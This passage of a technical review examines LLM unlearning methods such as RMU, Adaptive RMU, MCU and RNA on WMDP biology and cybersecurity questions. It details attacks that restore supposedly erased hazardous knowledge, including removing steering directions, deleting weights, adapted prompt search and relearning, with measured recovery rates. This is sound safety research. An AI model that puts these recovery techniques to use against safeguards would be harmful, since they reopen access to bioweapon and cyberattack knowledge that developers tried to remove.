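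A simplified calculation suggests why training does not just shorten the activations. Suppose that training can easily add one fixed vector to every hazardous token, but can't easily cancel the original activations, because they differ from token to token. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be one of these original activations, and assume it is at right angles to the random direction $\mathbf{u}$. Training then does best by adding $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which lowers the forget term from $\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2 + c^2$ to $\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2$. If $\mathbf{s}$ has length 2, the term falls from about 46 to 4, a drop of 91%. If $\mathbf{s}$ has length 15, the term falls from about 267 to 225, a drop of 16%, and the activation hardly gets longer (from 15 to 16.3).

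The added vector also does less damage in the second case. Each layer in Zephyr rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so the damage depends on how long the added vector is relative to the original signal. With $c$ at 6.5, a signal of length 2 is only 29% as long as the combined vector, while a signal of length 15 is 92% as long.

Dang and colleagues make a related point with a quantity they call noise sensitivity. They add a fixed noise vector $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ to the average activation on forget text, $\hat{h}$, and measure how much the output of the following layers, $g$, changes in proportion to its size:

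$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat{h} + \boldsymbol{\xi}) - g(\hat{h})\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat{h})\rVert^2}$$

In the original versions of Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, later layers are less sensitive, so they need a larger disturbance to produce the same disruption. In the RMU version of Zephyr, layer 8 is the least sensitive layer. This fits the account of RMU as filling the residual stream with noise, since a little more noise makes little difference when there is already so much.

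### Raising the coefficient

Dang and colleagues found that raising the steering coefficient $c$ lowers WMDP accuracy faster and further, but also lowers MMLU significantly. They argue that a larger $c$ should make the model's outputs more random, because the variance of $c\,\mathbf{u}$ grows with $c^2$. However, RMU draws $\mathbf{u}$ once and then fixes it, so $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is constant within any one model and has no variance. When measured over 30 generated tokens per question, the RMU model's highest token scores were generally lower than the original model's, which means it was less confident in what it wrote.

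A larger $c$ also aligned the activations more closely with $\mathbf{u}$, until most of the cosine similarities were near 1. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign of more accurate unlearning, but a longer junk vector would raise the cosine similarities even if the original signal were untouched. For example, with an unchanged signal of length 2 at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, the cosine rises from 0.96 when $c$ is 6.5 to 0.999 when $c$ is 50.

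No single value of $c$ suits every model and subject either. *REVS* (2024), which studies how to remove private details such as email addresses from language models, adapted RMU as a baseline and tuned it for two models and two kinds of data, keeping the target layer at 7. The best coefficient for Llama-3-8B was 1 on social security numbers and 1,000 on email addresses. For GPT-J-6B, it was 1,000 on social security numbers and 0.16 on email addresses. The tuning also changed the learning rate and the retain weight, so the coefficients can't be compared cleanly, but a developer still has little reason to reuse 6.5 on a new model.

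### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length $c$ with a multiple of the original activation's own length. Its forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}^{\text{adaptive}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\rVert\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $h_{\text{updated}}(x)$ is the activation at the target layer in the model under training, $h_{\text{frozen}}(x)$ is the same activation in an untouched copy, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The retain term is the same as in RMU. Each hazardous text now has its own target length, but all the targets still point along the same $\mathbf{u}$.

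The table continues the earlier example, with $\beta$ set to 5. The lengths 2 and 15 are invented for illustration.

| | Early layer, original length 2 | Later layer, original length 15 |
|---|---|---|
| RMU's target length ($c$ = 6.5) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Signal as a share of the combined length | 29% | 92% |
| Adaptive RMU's target length ($\beta$ = 5) | 10 | 75 |
| Signal as a share of the combined length | 20% | 20% |

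Adaptive RMU keeps the random vector at the same length relative to the original activation at every layer. The method needs no extra compute, because the original lengths can be calculated once and stored. It also saves some tuning, since developers no longer have to search for a new coefficient at each layer. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they still chose $\beta$ by hand, from 2, 3, 5 and 10.

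### What it does to the scores

At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, with $\beta$ at 5, Adaptive RMU lowered WMDP-Biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU. It lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 26.5%, compared with 28.8% for RMU. MMLU accuracy fell to 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a model that guesses will typically score within about a point of 25%. Adaptive RMU's score is consistent with guessing, while RMU's is a little too high. Removing those last few points increased the loss on MMLU from 1.3 points to 3.1.

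The gains were larger when averaged across layers. At layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU did on biology and 3.6 points more on cybersecurity. At layers 11 to 31, the differences were 15.6 and 9.6 points. Dang and colleagues report overall gains of 14.3 and 6.6 points, which are the plain averages of the two ranges. Weighting each range by its number of layers would give about 14.9 and 7.9.

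The early-layer average is surprising because these are the layers where RMU was supposed to work. Accuracy can't fall much below 25%, so an average improvement of 13 points means RMU averaged at least about 37% on biology there. Layer 7 was evidently one of the better layers for RMU, and RMU's results depend on the layer even within its effective range.

Adaptive RMU's results also depend on the layer, more in some models than in others. The table below gives WMDP-Biology accuracy at a few target layers, with MMLU in brackets. The last column shows how many of the 29 layers Dang and colleagues tried had biology accuracy below 40%.

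| Model | Original | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Layers below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8 (60.0) | 26.1 (56.5) | 27.1 (49.3) | 31.9 (58.2) | 42.5 (59.4) | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 (58.7) | 26.3 (55.7) | 31.4 (54.5) | 45.7 (57.6) | 66.3 (58.7) | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 (62.0) | 29.3 (60.0) | 62.8 (61.5) | 60.8 (61.9) | 69.9 (61.9) | 8 |

The claim that Adaptive RMU works at most layers does not hold for Llama-3-8B. The method barely lowered biology accuracy at layers 10 to 14, worked somewhat better at layers 15 to 19, and had almost no effect from layer 25 onward. Even on Yi-6B, where it did best, accuracy stayed at 63.3% with layer 8 as the target, but fell to about 26% with layer 7 or 9. Activation length cannot fully explain these differences between layers, because the adaptive target already corrects for it.

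The retain set also matters. When Dang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with WMDP's harmless biology and computing texts, Adaptive RMU had almost no effect at most layers of Zephyr. Biology accuracy fell below 30% only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU also fell to about 30%. They attribute this to overlapping vocabulary, which makes the forget and retain sets hard for the model to tell apart, and a longer target vector does not fix that.

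### The cost of a longer vector

MMLU understates the side effects because few of its questions contain the vocabulary that triggers the junk. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, which shares three authors with the paper that introduced Adaptive RMU, measured the effect of that vocabulary by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with a virus name that occurs often in the forget set. The change makes the questions no harder, and the original Zephyr scored 59.8% on them. The RMU model fell from 56.8% on the normal questions to 47.3% on the altered ones, and the Adaptive RMU model fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. Longer phrases from the forget set lowered the scores further, to 41.8% and 39.8% with sixteen-word phrases.

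The same paper then varied $c$ and $\beta$ at layer 7 and found that accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as either increased. This counts against later layers, which need longer vectors to have any effect. The paper therefore recommends early target layers, which is roughly what RMU used originally.

Removing a broad subject can do much more damage to the model's other knowledge. Dang and colleagues also used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr. At layer 7, accuracy on all three fell to between 23.8% and 27.0%, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%.

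### Does a failed prompt search show removal?

Dang and colleagues base their explanation of why RMU defeats gradient-guided prompt search on one assumption. After successful unlearning, they suppose, the activation at the target layer is

$$h(x) = c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

for every hazardous prompt $x$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a small error. RMU fixes $c$ and $\mathbf{u}$ before training, so rewording the prompt can change only $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and the gradient approaches zero along with it. For evidence they rely on the failed search that Li and colleagues had reported.

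The argument explains why a search might fail, but they also write that RMU erases the unwanted knowledge and stops it from resurfacing. A near-zero gradient is not evidence of this, as Łucki and colleagues showed with their adapted search.

Removing $c\,\mathbf{u}$ from the stream also tests the assumption directly, because this can restore accuracy only if $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ still contains most of what the model needs to answer.

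### Removing the junk from both models

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports this test, along with others adapted from Łucki and colleagues, on RMU and Adaptive RMU versions of Zephyr. At each layer, the direction to remove is the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations.

The paper uses two versions of each test, one built from biology text and one from cybersecurity text. The table gives the resulting WMDP-Biology scores. The original model scored 64.5%. The recovery fractions are calculated from the published scores.

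| Test | RMU, biology text | Adaptive RMU, biology text | RMU, cybersecurity text | Adaptive RMU, cybersecurity text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.0% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 29.4% |
| Removing directions | 64.0% (99%) | 64.8% (101%) | 61.2% (91%) | 61.4% (91%) |
| Deleting selected weights | 57.7% (81%) | 57.0% (79%) | 53.9% (71%) | 53.1% (68%) |
| Adapted prompt search | 30.9% (8%) | 43.9% (41%) | 27.4% (−2%) | 41.3% (34%) |

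Removing directions calculated from biology text restored virtually all of the lost biology accuracy in both models. Removing directions calculated from cybersecurity text restored slightly less, 91% in both models, but this result is more informative because it addresses an objection from Feng and colleagues that an attack may introduce the answers it appears to recover. Directions calculated from cybersecurity text can hardly contain the answers to biology questions, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

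The directions presumably transfer because RMU's junk points in much the same direction for both subjects. On the cybersecurity questions, directions from cybersecurity text raised RMU's accuracy from 28.6% to 39.8% and Adaptive RMU's from 27.9% to 39.6%. Each gain recovered 71% of the lost accuracy, though the loss was only about 16 points.

The tests have one significant gap. They used an Adaptive RMU model with $\beta$ at 3, which started at 29.4% on biology, and not the $\beta$ = 5 model that had reached 23.7%. There is good reason to expect the same result from the stronger setting, however. Write the activation as the surviving signal $\mathbf{s}$ plus junk of length $a$ along a unit direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$. Blocking that direction gives

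$$(\mathbf{s} + a\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}) - \big((\mathbf{s} + a\,\hat{\mathbf{u}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}}\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}} = \mathbf{s} - (\mathbf{s}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

The result doesn't depend on the length $a$, so a tester who has the right direction can remove a long junk vector as easily as a short one. A larger $c$ or $\beta$ would help only if it also made training destroy more of $\mathbf{s}$. Neither loss specifically rewards this, since training can get close to the target just by adding more junk. Deeb and Roger's results from retraining a strengthened RMU model are consistent with this.

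Deleting selected weights gave a similar result, with recovery in the two models differing by no more than about three points. The tester tried 25 settings and reported the best, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. When Łucki and colleagues ran this test on the released RMU model, they needed to delete only 0.9% of its weights to undo the unlearning, so the unlearning probably did not erase much from the rest.

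The prompt search is the only test on which the two models clearly differ, and Adaptive RMU did worse. This fits poorly with the idea that stronger steering protects against such searches, although the published settings don't show whether $\beta$ = 3 produced a longer vector than $c$ = 6.5 at that layer. RMU's low score of 30.9% is also weak evidence that it resists these searches, because Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on the released RMU model with the same kind of search. The search's success seems to vary a good deal between runs or between copies of the model. The RMU model that regained almost no accuracy under the prompt search also regained 99% of its lost accuracy when the tester removed directions.

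Fine-tuning produced more mixed results. Training on forget text for cybersecurity or biology alone restored knowledge of both subjects. But after training on Wikitext, which is largely unrelated to either, the unlearned models stayed substantially below the original. Wikitext was also the retain set during unlearning, so the models had already learned to process it without disturbing the junk. That may be why further training on Wikitext removed little of the junk.

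The authors had changed their minds by their second paper, in which they write that current unlearning methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge".

### Why the 2024 note recovered only 71%

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 71% of the biology accuracy lost to RMU, well short of the 91% to 101% above. The methods differ mainly in the number of directions. Arditi and Chughtai estimated one junk direction for each subject and blocked the same two at every layer. Łucki and colleagues allowed a different direction at each layer. On the same released model, they report 54.2% accuracy for the single-direction method and 64.7% for their own, or recovery fractions of 70% and 101%.

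The disruption probably points in different directions at different layers, so blocking a single direction throughout the network would miss part of it. Layers 5, 6 and 7 each add some of the disruption, and every later layer processes it and adds further output that depends on it. The two teams also estimated their directions from different text, which may account for some of the gap.

Removing a separate direction at each layer did not damage the model in other ways. Its MMLU score was 57.1% before and 57.3% afterwards. A developer also gains little by keeping the original weights private, because Łucki and colleagues describe a version of the test that works without them, and anyone can download the original weights of many open models, including Zephyr.

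### Other layers, several layers and more weights

The recovery tests all used layer 7. Dang and colleagues measured how far Adaptive RMU lowers accuracy at later layers, but no published study seems to have tested whether those models are harder to reverse. They would probably be easier to reverse, because training changes only the target layer and the two before it. Łucki and colleagues could read correct answers from the original Zephyr's activations at layer 19. If a developer chose layer 25 as the target, layers 1 to 22 would be unchanged, and anyone with the weights could still read the answers at layer 19. An early target layer at least disrupts the activations before the answer has formed.

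There is equally little evidence on whether updating more weights helps. Dang and colleagues list updating only three layers as a limitation of their work, and they kept that restriction in their second paper to save memory. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RMU in which the developer tunes the target layer, the layers to update and the steering coefficient separately to control how widely the changes spread through the network. This version would make it easy to test whether widely spread changes are harder to undo, but it isn't itself evidence either way.

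Steering several layers at once also appears to be untested against recovery. It might defeat Arditi and Chughtai's method, particularly if each layer had its own random vector. It would be less likely to defeat Łucki and colleagues' version, which already removes a separate direction at every layer. Both versions rely on the disruption lying along a few fixed directions, and changing the layer or the coefficient doesn't alter that.

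## Does changing the target of the steering help?

RMU hides hazardous knowledge by pushing activations toward a vector with a fixed direction, so a natural fix is to change what the loss pushes activations toward or holds them to. These changes have made unlearned models more useful but have done little to prevent the knowledge from being recovered. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the proposal with the most evidence, barely helped RMU by itself. Retraining restored 87% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy with MCU and 90% without it. MCU worked better when combined with a technique that filters the weight updates, and best with a loss that has no fixed target vector.

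### Adding a vector instead of replacing the activation

RMU's forget term trains the model to replace each hazardous activation with $c\,\mathbf{u}$. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* includes a variant called Random Steering Vector (RSV), which instead trains the model to add a random vector of fixed length to the original activation. A perfectly trained RSV model would therefore keep all the original information.

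In the direction-removal test on Zephyr-7B, RSV lowered WMDP-Biology accuracy from 64.5% to 27.8%. Removing directions calculated from biology text raised it to 61.9%, recovering 93% of the lost accuracy. Directions calculated from cybersecurity text recovered only 62%, compared with 91% for RMU. This is probably because RSV draws its vector from a normal distribution, and two such vectors are almost at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, while RMU's vectors have only positive entries and so resemble one another. If each subject had its own vector, removing the wrong subject's direction would recover less accuracy from RSV, but removing the right one still recovers nearly all of it.

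A developer might try to avoid this by drawing a new vector at every training step. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, argue that this would stop the unlearning from working, because the pushes would point in unrelated directions. The mathematics supports them. If $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a fresh random vector of length one, with no preferred direction, the average forget loss is

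$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}\lVert h_{\text{updated}} - (h_{\text{frozen}} + c\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{updated}} - h_{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2 + c^2$$

which is lowest when the activation doesn't change at all. Additive steering thus needs a fixed vector, and a fixed vector is what the direction-removal test finds.

### Dominant and minor directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, keep RMU's fixed vector but restrict the directions in which moving the activations lowers the loss. They use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. They call the first few directions dominant components and the rest minor components.

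Suppose each activation had only two numbers and could be plotted as a point. On hazardous text, the points form a long, flat cloud, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The variances are therefore 100 and 1, so the horizontal direction accounts for 99% of the variation. That direction might reflect something many passages share, such as how technical they are, while the vertical direction might reflect a detail that differs from passage to passage.

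To measure how far a relearning attack reverses unlearning along the $k$-th direction, Xiao and colleagues calculate

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{r_k - u_k}{o_k - u_k}$$

where $o_k$, $u_k$ and $r_k$ are the activation's positions along that direction in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. If unlearning moves a point from (12, 1) to (2, 0.5) and relearning moves it to (11, 0.6), the recovery ratio is 90% horizontally and 20% vertically.

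The measurements covered MLP outputs at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mostly along the first few components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change but much less of the change along the minor components. The same pattern held for negative preference optimisation and RMU.

These measurements should be interpreted with some caution. Activations already vary widely along the dominant directions, so larger changes there are unsurprising. The recovery ratio can be very noisy along a minor direction that unlearning barely changed, because its denominator is close to zero. The ratio also measures only activations, and a retrained model may answer correctly without returning to its old ones.

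### The projected loss

MCU removes the dominant part of an activation before the loss sees it. For a chosen number of directions $K$, the projected activation is

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - V V^\top \mathbf{h}$$

where the columns of the matrix $V$ are the directions to remove, each of length one. The first points along the average activation on the forget set, and the others are the top $K-1$ principal components. Xiao and colleagues set $K$ to 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology, out of 4,096 dimensions. The forget term of the combined method, RMU-MCU, is

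$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU-MCU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\sum_{t \in x}\lVert \mathcal{P}_\perp(\mathbf{h}(t)) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

In the two-dimensional example, projection turns (12, 1) into (0, 1). Moving the point left or right no longer changes the loss, so training can lower it only by moving the point up or down. However, a change to the weights that moves an activation vertically may also move it horizontally, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

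The main weakness of RMU-MCU seems to me to be that the target is still $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Removing 32 of 4,096 directions normally changes a random vector very little, so the trained model's activations should still be pushed toward almost the same vector on every hazardous prompt. A direction-removal test would probably work about as well as it does on plain RMU. Xiao and colleagues concentrate on relearning and leave attacks on the running model to future work.

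### What the theorems assume

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the pattern. Their second theorem states that after $T$ relearning steps

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $a$ is a positive constant. In the example, an attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change along the horizontal direction would reverse only 3% along the vertical one. Reversing 95% of the vertical change would take 100 times as many steps.

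The proof assumes that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights, and that an update computed on one text shifts the activations on every other text in the same way. These assumptions hold exactly only for an infinitely wide network. Xiao and colleagues argue that they are a fair approximation when training is short and gentle.

Another assumption conflicts with how RMU works. A companion theorem, on why unlearning mostly changes dominant directions, requires the target vector's contribution, $c^2$, to be small compared with $\sigma_1^2$, the variance along the widest direction. But RMU works well only when $c$ is larger than the length of the original activations, and their average squared length is at least $\sigma_1^2$, so $c^2$ is larger than $\sigma_1^2$. The measured pattern may still hold for RMU, but the proof does not explain it.

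The relearning theorem also assumes that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is reasonable for an attacker who trains on related facts. For very long attacks, Xiao and colleagues separately suggest that minor directions hold details specific to individual texts, and that gradients from training on other texts therefore cancel out and can never restore those details.

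If that were right, disrupting the minor directions could come close to removing the knowledge. But the argument assumes that minor directions hold few shared features, and it only works if unlearning destroys the details. RMU-MCU can lower its loss by adding the same vector to all the details, which leaves the differences between them intact.

### What relearning recovered

Xiao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. They retrained on 80% of the facts, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the two WMDP subjects and 30 on the dates of twentieth-century events. They reported the highest accuracy reached during retraining, after smoothing, which favours the attacker.

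Some of the models also used Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters each weight update to remove its most common directions. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after retraining, with recovery fractions calculated from the published scores. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on the dates.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
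|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% (90%) | 26.7% → 49.8% (62%) | 33.0% → 64.3% (88%) |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% (87%) | 28.0% → 48.7% (58%) | 30.8% → 54.9% (64%) |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% (76%) | 27.9% → 47.6% (55%) | 30.7% → 37.4% (18%) |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% (45%) | 32.2% → 39.5% (23%) | 31.7% → 33.7% (5%) |

MCU alone lowered retrained accuracy by only 0.7 points on cybersecurity and 1.1 on biology. The full sets had just 203 and 144 questions, so the withheld fifth contained about 41 and 29. Both gains are worth less than a single question. (The scores average the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so they can change by less than one question's worth.)

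The gain on the dates was much larger, at 9.4 points, but MCU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 56.8% to 52.0%, so some of the apparent resistance may be general damage. RMU had already lowered these models' MMLU scores from 65.1% to as little as 45.5%, whereas the earlier runs on Zephyr lost only a point or two. The retain sets may partly explain the larger drops. Xiao and colleagues used text from the same field as the forget set, and Li and colleagues had found that such text works worse than Wikipedia articles.

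CIR prevented most of this damage for the two WMDP subjects, and MCU helped much more once CIR was in place. The structure of a weight update suggests why. For a weight matrix with input activation $\mathbf{a}$ and output gradient $\mathbf{g}$, one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{a}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. MCU confines the gradient at the target layer to minor directions, but $\mathbf{a}$ still contains everything that hazardous texts have in common. Retraining on any text with the same common features can therefore reach the altered weights and change them back. CIR filters both $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{a}$. This is my reading of the results, though it fits the account that Xiao and colleagues give of CIR.

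The most robust models replaced RMU's loss with MLP Breaking, which comes from the same work as CIR and trains each MLP output to stop pointing in its original direction. Each token has its own original output, so there is no single vector to push toward. With CIR, these models scored 37.2% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology after retraining. Adding MCU lowered the scores to 31.6% and 26.4%, which correspond to recovery fractions of 18% and 9%, and kept MMLU within a point of the original. When Xiao and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack, MCU still lowered accuracy after retraining by about six points on cybersecurity and four on biology.

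The choice of directions also mattered. Removing the same number of middling or random directions from the loss left retrained accuracy close to that of MLP Breaking and CIR alone. On cybersecurity, it was 36.9% with middling directions and 37.6% with random ones, compared with 31.6% with the dominant ones. This is better evidence for the theory than the theorems are, because only the removed directions changed.

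The size of the benefit is less certain. On biology, retrained accuracy was 36.7% with $K$ set to 2, which is worse than without MCU, and 24.3% with $K$ set to 4. The small test may explain this difference. In two of six comparisons, retrained accuracy was lower when CIR was combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still perform well after small changes, than when it was combined with MCU. In one of these, MLP Breaking on cybersecurity, sharpness-aware minimisation gave 28.5% and a slightly higher MMLU score.

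MCU also lowered retrained accuracy on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. On cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 24.3% for Gemma and from 41.7% to 36.4% for Qwen. All of these runs used MLP Breaking and CIR, so they don't show that RMU-MCU works on other models.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Xiao and colleagues did test an attacker who targets the activations directly, by training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on the known facts. As before, the model is then tested on the remaining facts. The score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 25.2% to 58.6% on cybersecurity, slightly above the original model's. With MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, the score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% on cybersecurity and from 23.9% to 28.0% on biology.

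They did not report this attack on RMU-MCU, so it is not direct evidence about a repaired RMU. It also may not be a very demanding test of the model they did attack. They describe it as strictly stronger than ordinary retraining, but on cybersecurity ordinary retraining had brought the same model to 31.6%, almost three points higher than this attack did. The attacker knew that the defence altered activations but did not specifically exploit the split between dominant and minor directions. A defence that withstands this attack could still fail against an attack designed around that split.

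### Noise in the retain term

Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) changes RMU's other term, the retain term, which keeps activations on ordinary text close to the frozen model's. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* proposes it mainly to keep the model working when a word from the forget set appears in a harmless question. During training, RNA adds a small random vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the frozen model's activation on retain text at one layer. Each $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is drawn afresh from a normal distribution with variance $\nu$ in every dimension. The retain term then compares the activation of the model being trained with this noisy one. The finished model contains no added noise.

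The paper motivates RNA by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which somebody tampers with training data so that a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. In RMU, the forget set acts as the tampered data, words such as virus names act as triggers, and the response is an activation near $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Training on the retain set serves as the defence. The comparison explains why an unlearned model can fail on a harmless question, and implies that the knowledge is still present when the input contains no trigger.

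How the noise helps is less clear. If it enters at the target layer, the average retain loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\lVert h_{\text{updated}} - (h_{\text{frozen}} + \boldsymbol{\delta})\rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{updated}} - h_{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2 + d\,\nu$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The last term is a constant, so on average the noise pulls the weights nowhere new. Any benefit must come from the jitter it adds to individual training steps. The paper suggests that this pushes the model toward weights where small disturbances matter less.

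Its formal guarantee is weak. The theorem estimates the probability that RNA cancels the harm a trigger word does as

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{g}'\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{g}\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is now the variance of the disturbance from the trigger word, and $\mathbf{g}'$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are the gradients of the loss with and without that word. With $\eta = \nu$ and gradients of equal length, the probability is about 35%. It can never exceed 50%, although the paper says that the result holds with high probability. The derivation also treats the finished model's activations as noisy, which they are not.

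In experiments, RNA partly restored accuracy on MMLU questions altered to include a virus name. The RMU model's score rose from 47.3% to 52.3% and the Adaptive RMU model's from 43.3% to 56.6%, compared with 59.8% for the original model. RNA weakened the unlearning only slightly, raising average WMDP accuracy by less than two points, and it hardly changed ordinary MMLU accuracy. However, it did not help RMU when the inserted text was a phrase of two, four or eight words from the forget set.

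### What the noise does to recovery

RNA's effect on recovery varies by test. The table shows WMDP-Biology accuracy for Zephyr-7B under the tests described in the previous section, with recovery fractions in brackets. The second column lists the text the tester used to build each attack.

| Test | Text | RMU | RMU + RNA | Adaptive RMU | Adaptive RMU + RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 28.0% | 30.5% | 29.4% | 31.3% |
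| Removing directions | Biology | 64.0% (99%) | 59.4% (85%) | 64.8% (101%) | 58.8% (83%) |
| Removing directions | Cybersecurity | 61.2% (91%) | 58.1% (81%) | 61.4% (91%) | 55.9% (74%) |
| Deleting selected weights | Biology | 57.7% (81%) | 56.8% (77%) | 57.0% (79%) | 56.1% (75%) |
| Deleting selected weights | Cybersecurity | 53.9% (71%) | 50.0% (57%) | 53.1% (68%) | 57.3% (78%) |
| Adapted prompt search | Biology | 30.9% (8%) | 42.8% (36%) | 43.9% (41%) | 34.6% (10%) |
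| Adapted prompt search | Cybersecurity | 27.4% (−2%) | 30.7% (1%) | 41.3% (34%) | 34.2% (9%) |

With RNA, removing directions recovered three to six points less in all four comparisons, but it still restored at least 74% of the lost accuracy. Deleting weights also usually recovered slightly less, except that with cybersecurity text it recovered four points more from Adaptive RMU. Adding RNA made the prompt search less effective against Adaptive RMU but more effective against RMU. The paper concludes that RNA does not consistently strengthen or weaken resistance to these attacks.

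However, the RNA models appeared to relearn faster when fine-tuned on between 5 and 1,000 forget-set samples, and they generally regained more accuracy when fine-tuned on Wikitext. The paper attributes this to the same smoothing that makes the models tolerate trigger words, which may also make them easier to train further. For a developer who publishes the weights, faster relearning probably matters more than a few points of resistance to direction removal.

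### Choosing which features to disturb

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* tries to protect ordinary knowledge by steering some dimensions more than others. Its method, SRMU, compares the average activation on the forget set, $v_f$, with the average on the retain set, $v_r$, in each dimension. The best-performing version gives a dimension the weight

$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

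where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. SRMU rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, gives each a random plus or minus sign, and multiplies the result by a steering coefficient to obtain the target vector.

With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU did about as well as RMU. It scored 28.5% on biology, 25.8% on cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with RMU's 28.8%, 28.0% and 56.9%. SRMU's advantage was clearer when the retain set came from the same field as the forget set. Its biology accuracy was then 38.3%, still well above guessing, compared with 48.5% for RMU at similar MMLU scores.

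The weighting mostly limits side effects. Without it, average WMDP accuracy was slightly lower (25.0% instead of 27.2%), but MMLU accuracy dropped from 57.1% to 51.7%. The paper tests no recovery attack. Its algorithm calculates the weights once, before training, so the target is again a single fixed vector, and there is no obvious reason why it would be harder to remove than RMU's in a direction-removal test.

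### Targets with a meaning

The target vector can also represent a concept. Dang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues that steers hazardous activations toward those for questions the model cannot answer, such as questions about invented people or things, so that the model still writes coherent text. Dang and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers to distinguish activations on contrasting prompts, such as true and false answers, and used each classifier's weights as the direction for its concept. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn by adding such a direction to its activations on hazardous text. With the truthfulness direction, average WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With a random vector, the truthfulness score was almost unchanged, at 38.4%.

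The meaning of the target therefore spread to prompts unrelated to the forget set, sometimes with unwanted effects. After steering from negative toward positive sentiment, the model recognised only 43.9% of negative film reviews as negative, down from 82.5%. Dang and colleagues present these methods as experiments on side effects, not as improvements in robustness, and adding a concept vector still means adding one fixed direction.

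## Does training against an adversary in the activations help?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes RMU train against attempts to bring the knowledge back, which changing the layer, the coefficient or the target does not do. At each training step, an optimiser searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model predict hazardous text again, and the model then learns to resist that change. In its first published test, RMU with LAT (RMU-LAT) scored lower than plain RMU both before and after a short relearning attack, but the attack raised both models' scores by almost exactly the same number of points. The adversary seems to have made the initial drop larger without making it harder to reverse.

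### Attacking activations instead of prompts

In ordinary adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, trains the model to behave well on them, and repeats. The search is slow because prompts are made of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. The trained models also tend to fail on kinds of attack that weren't included in training.

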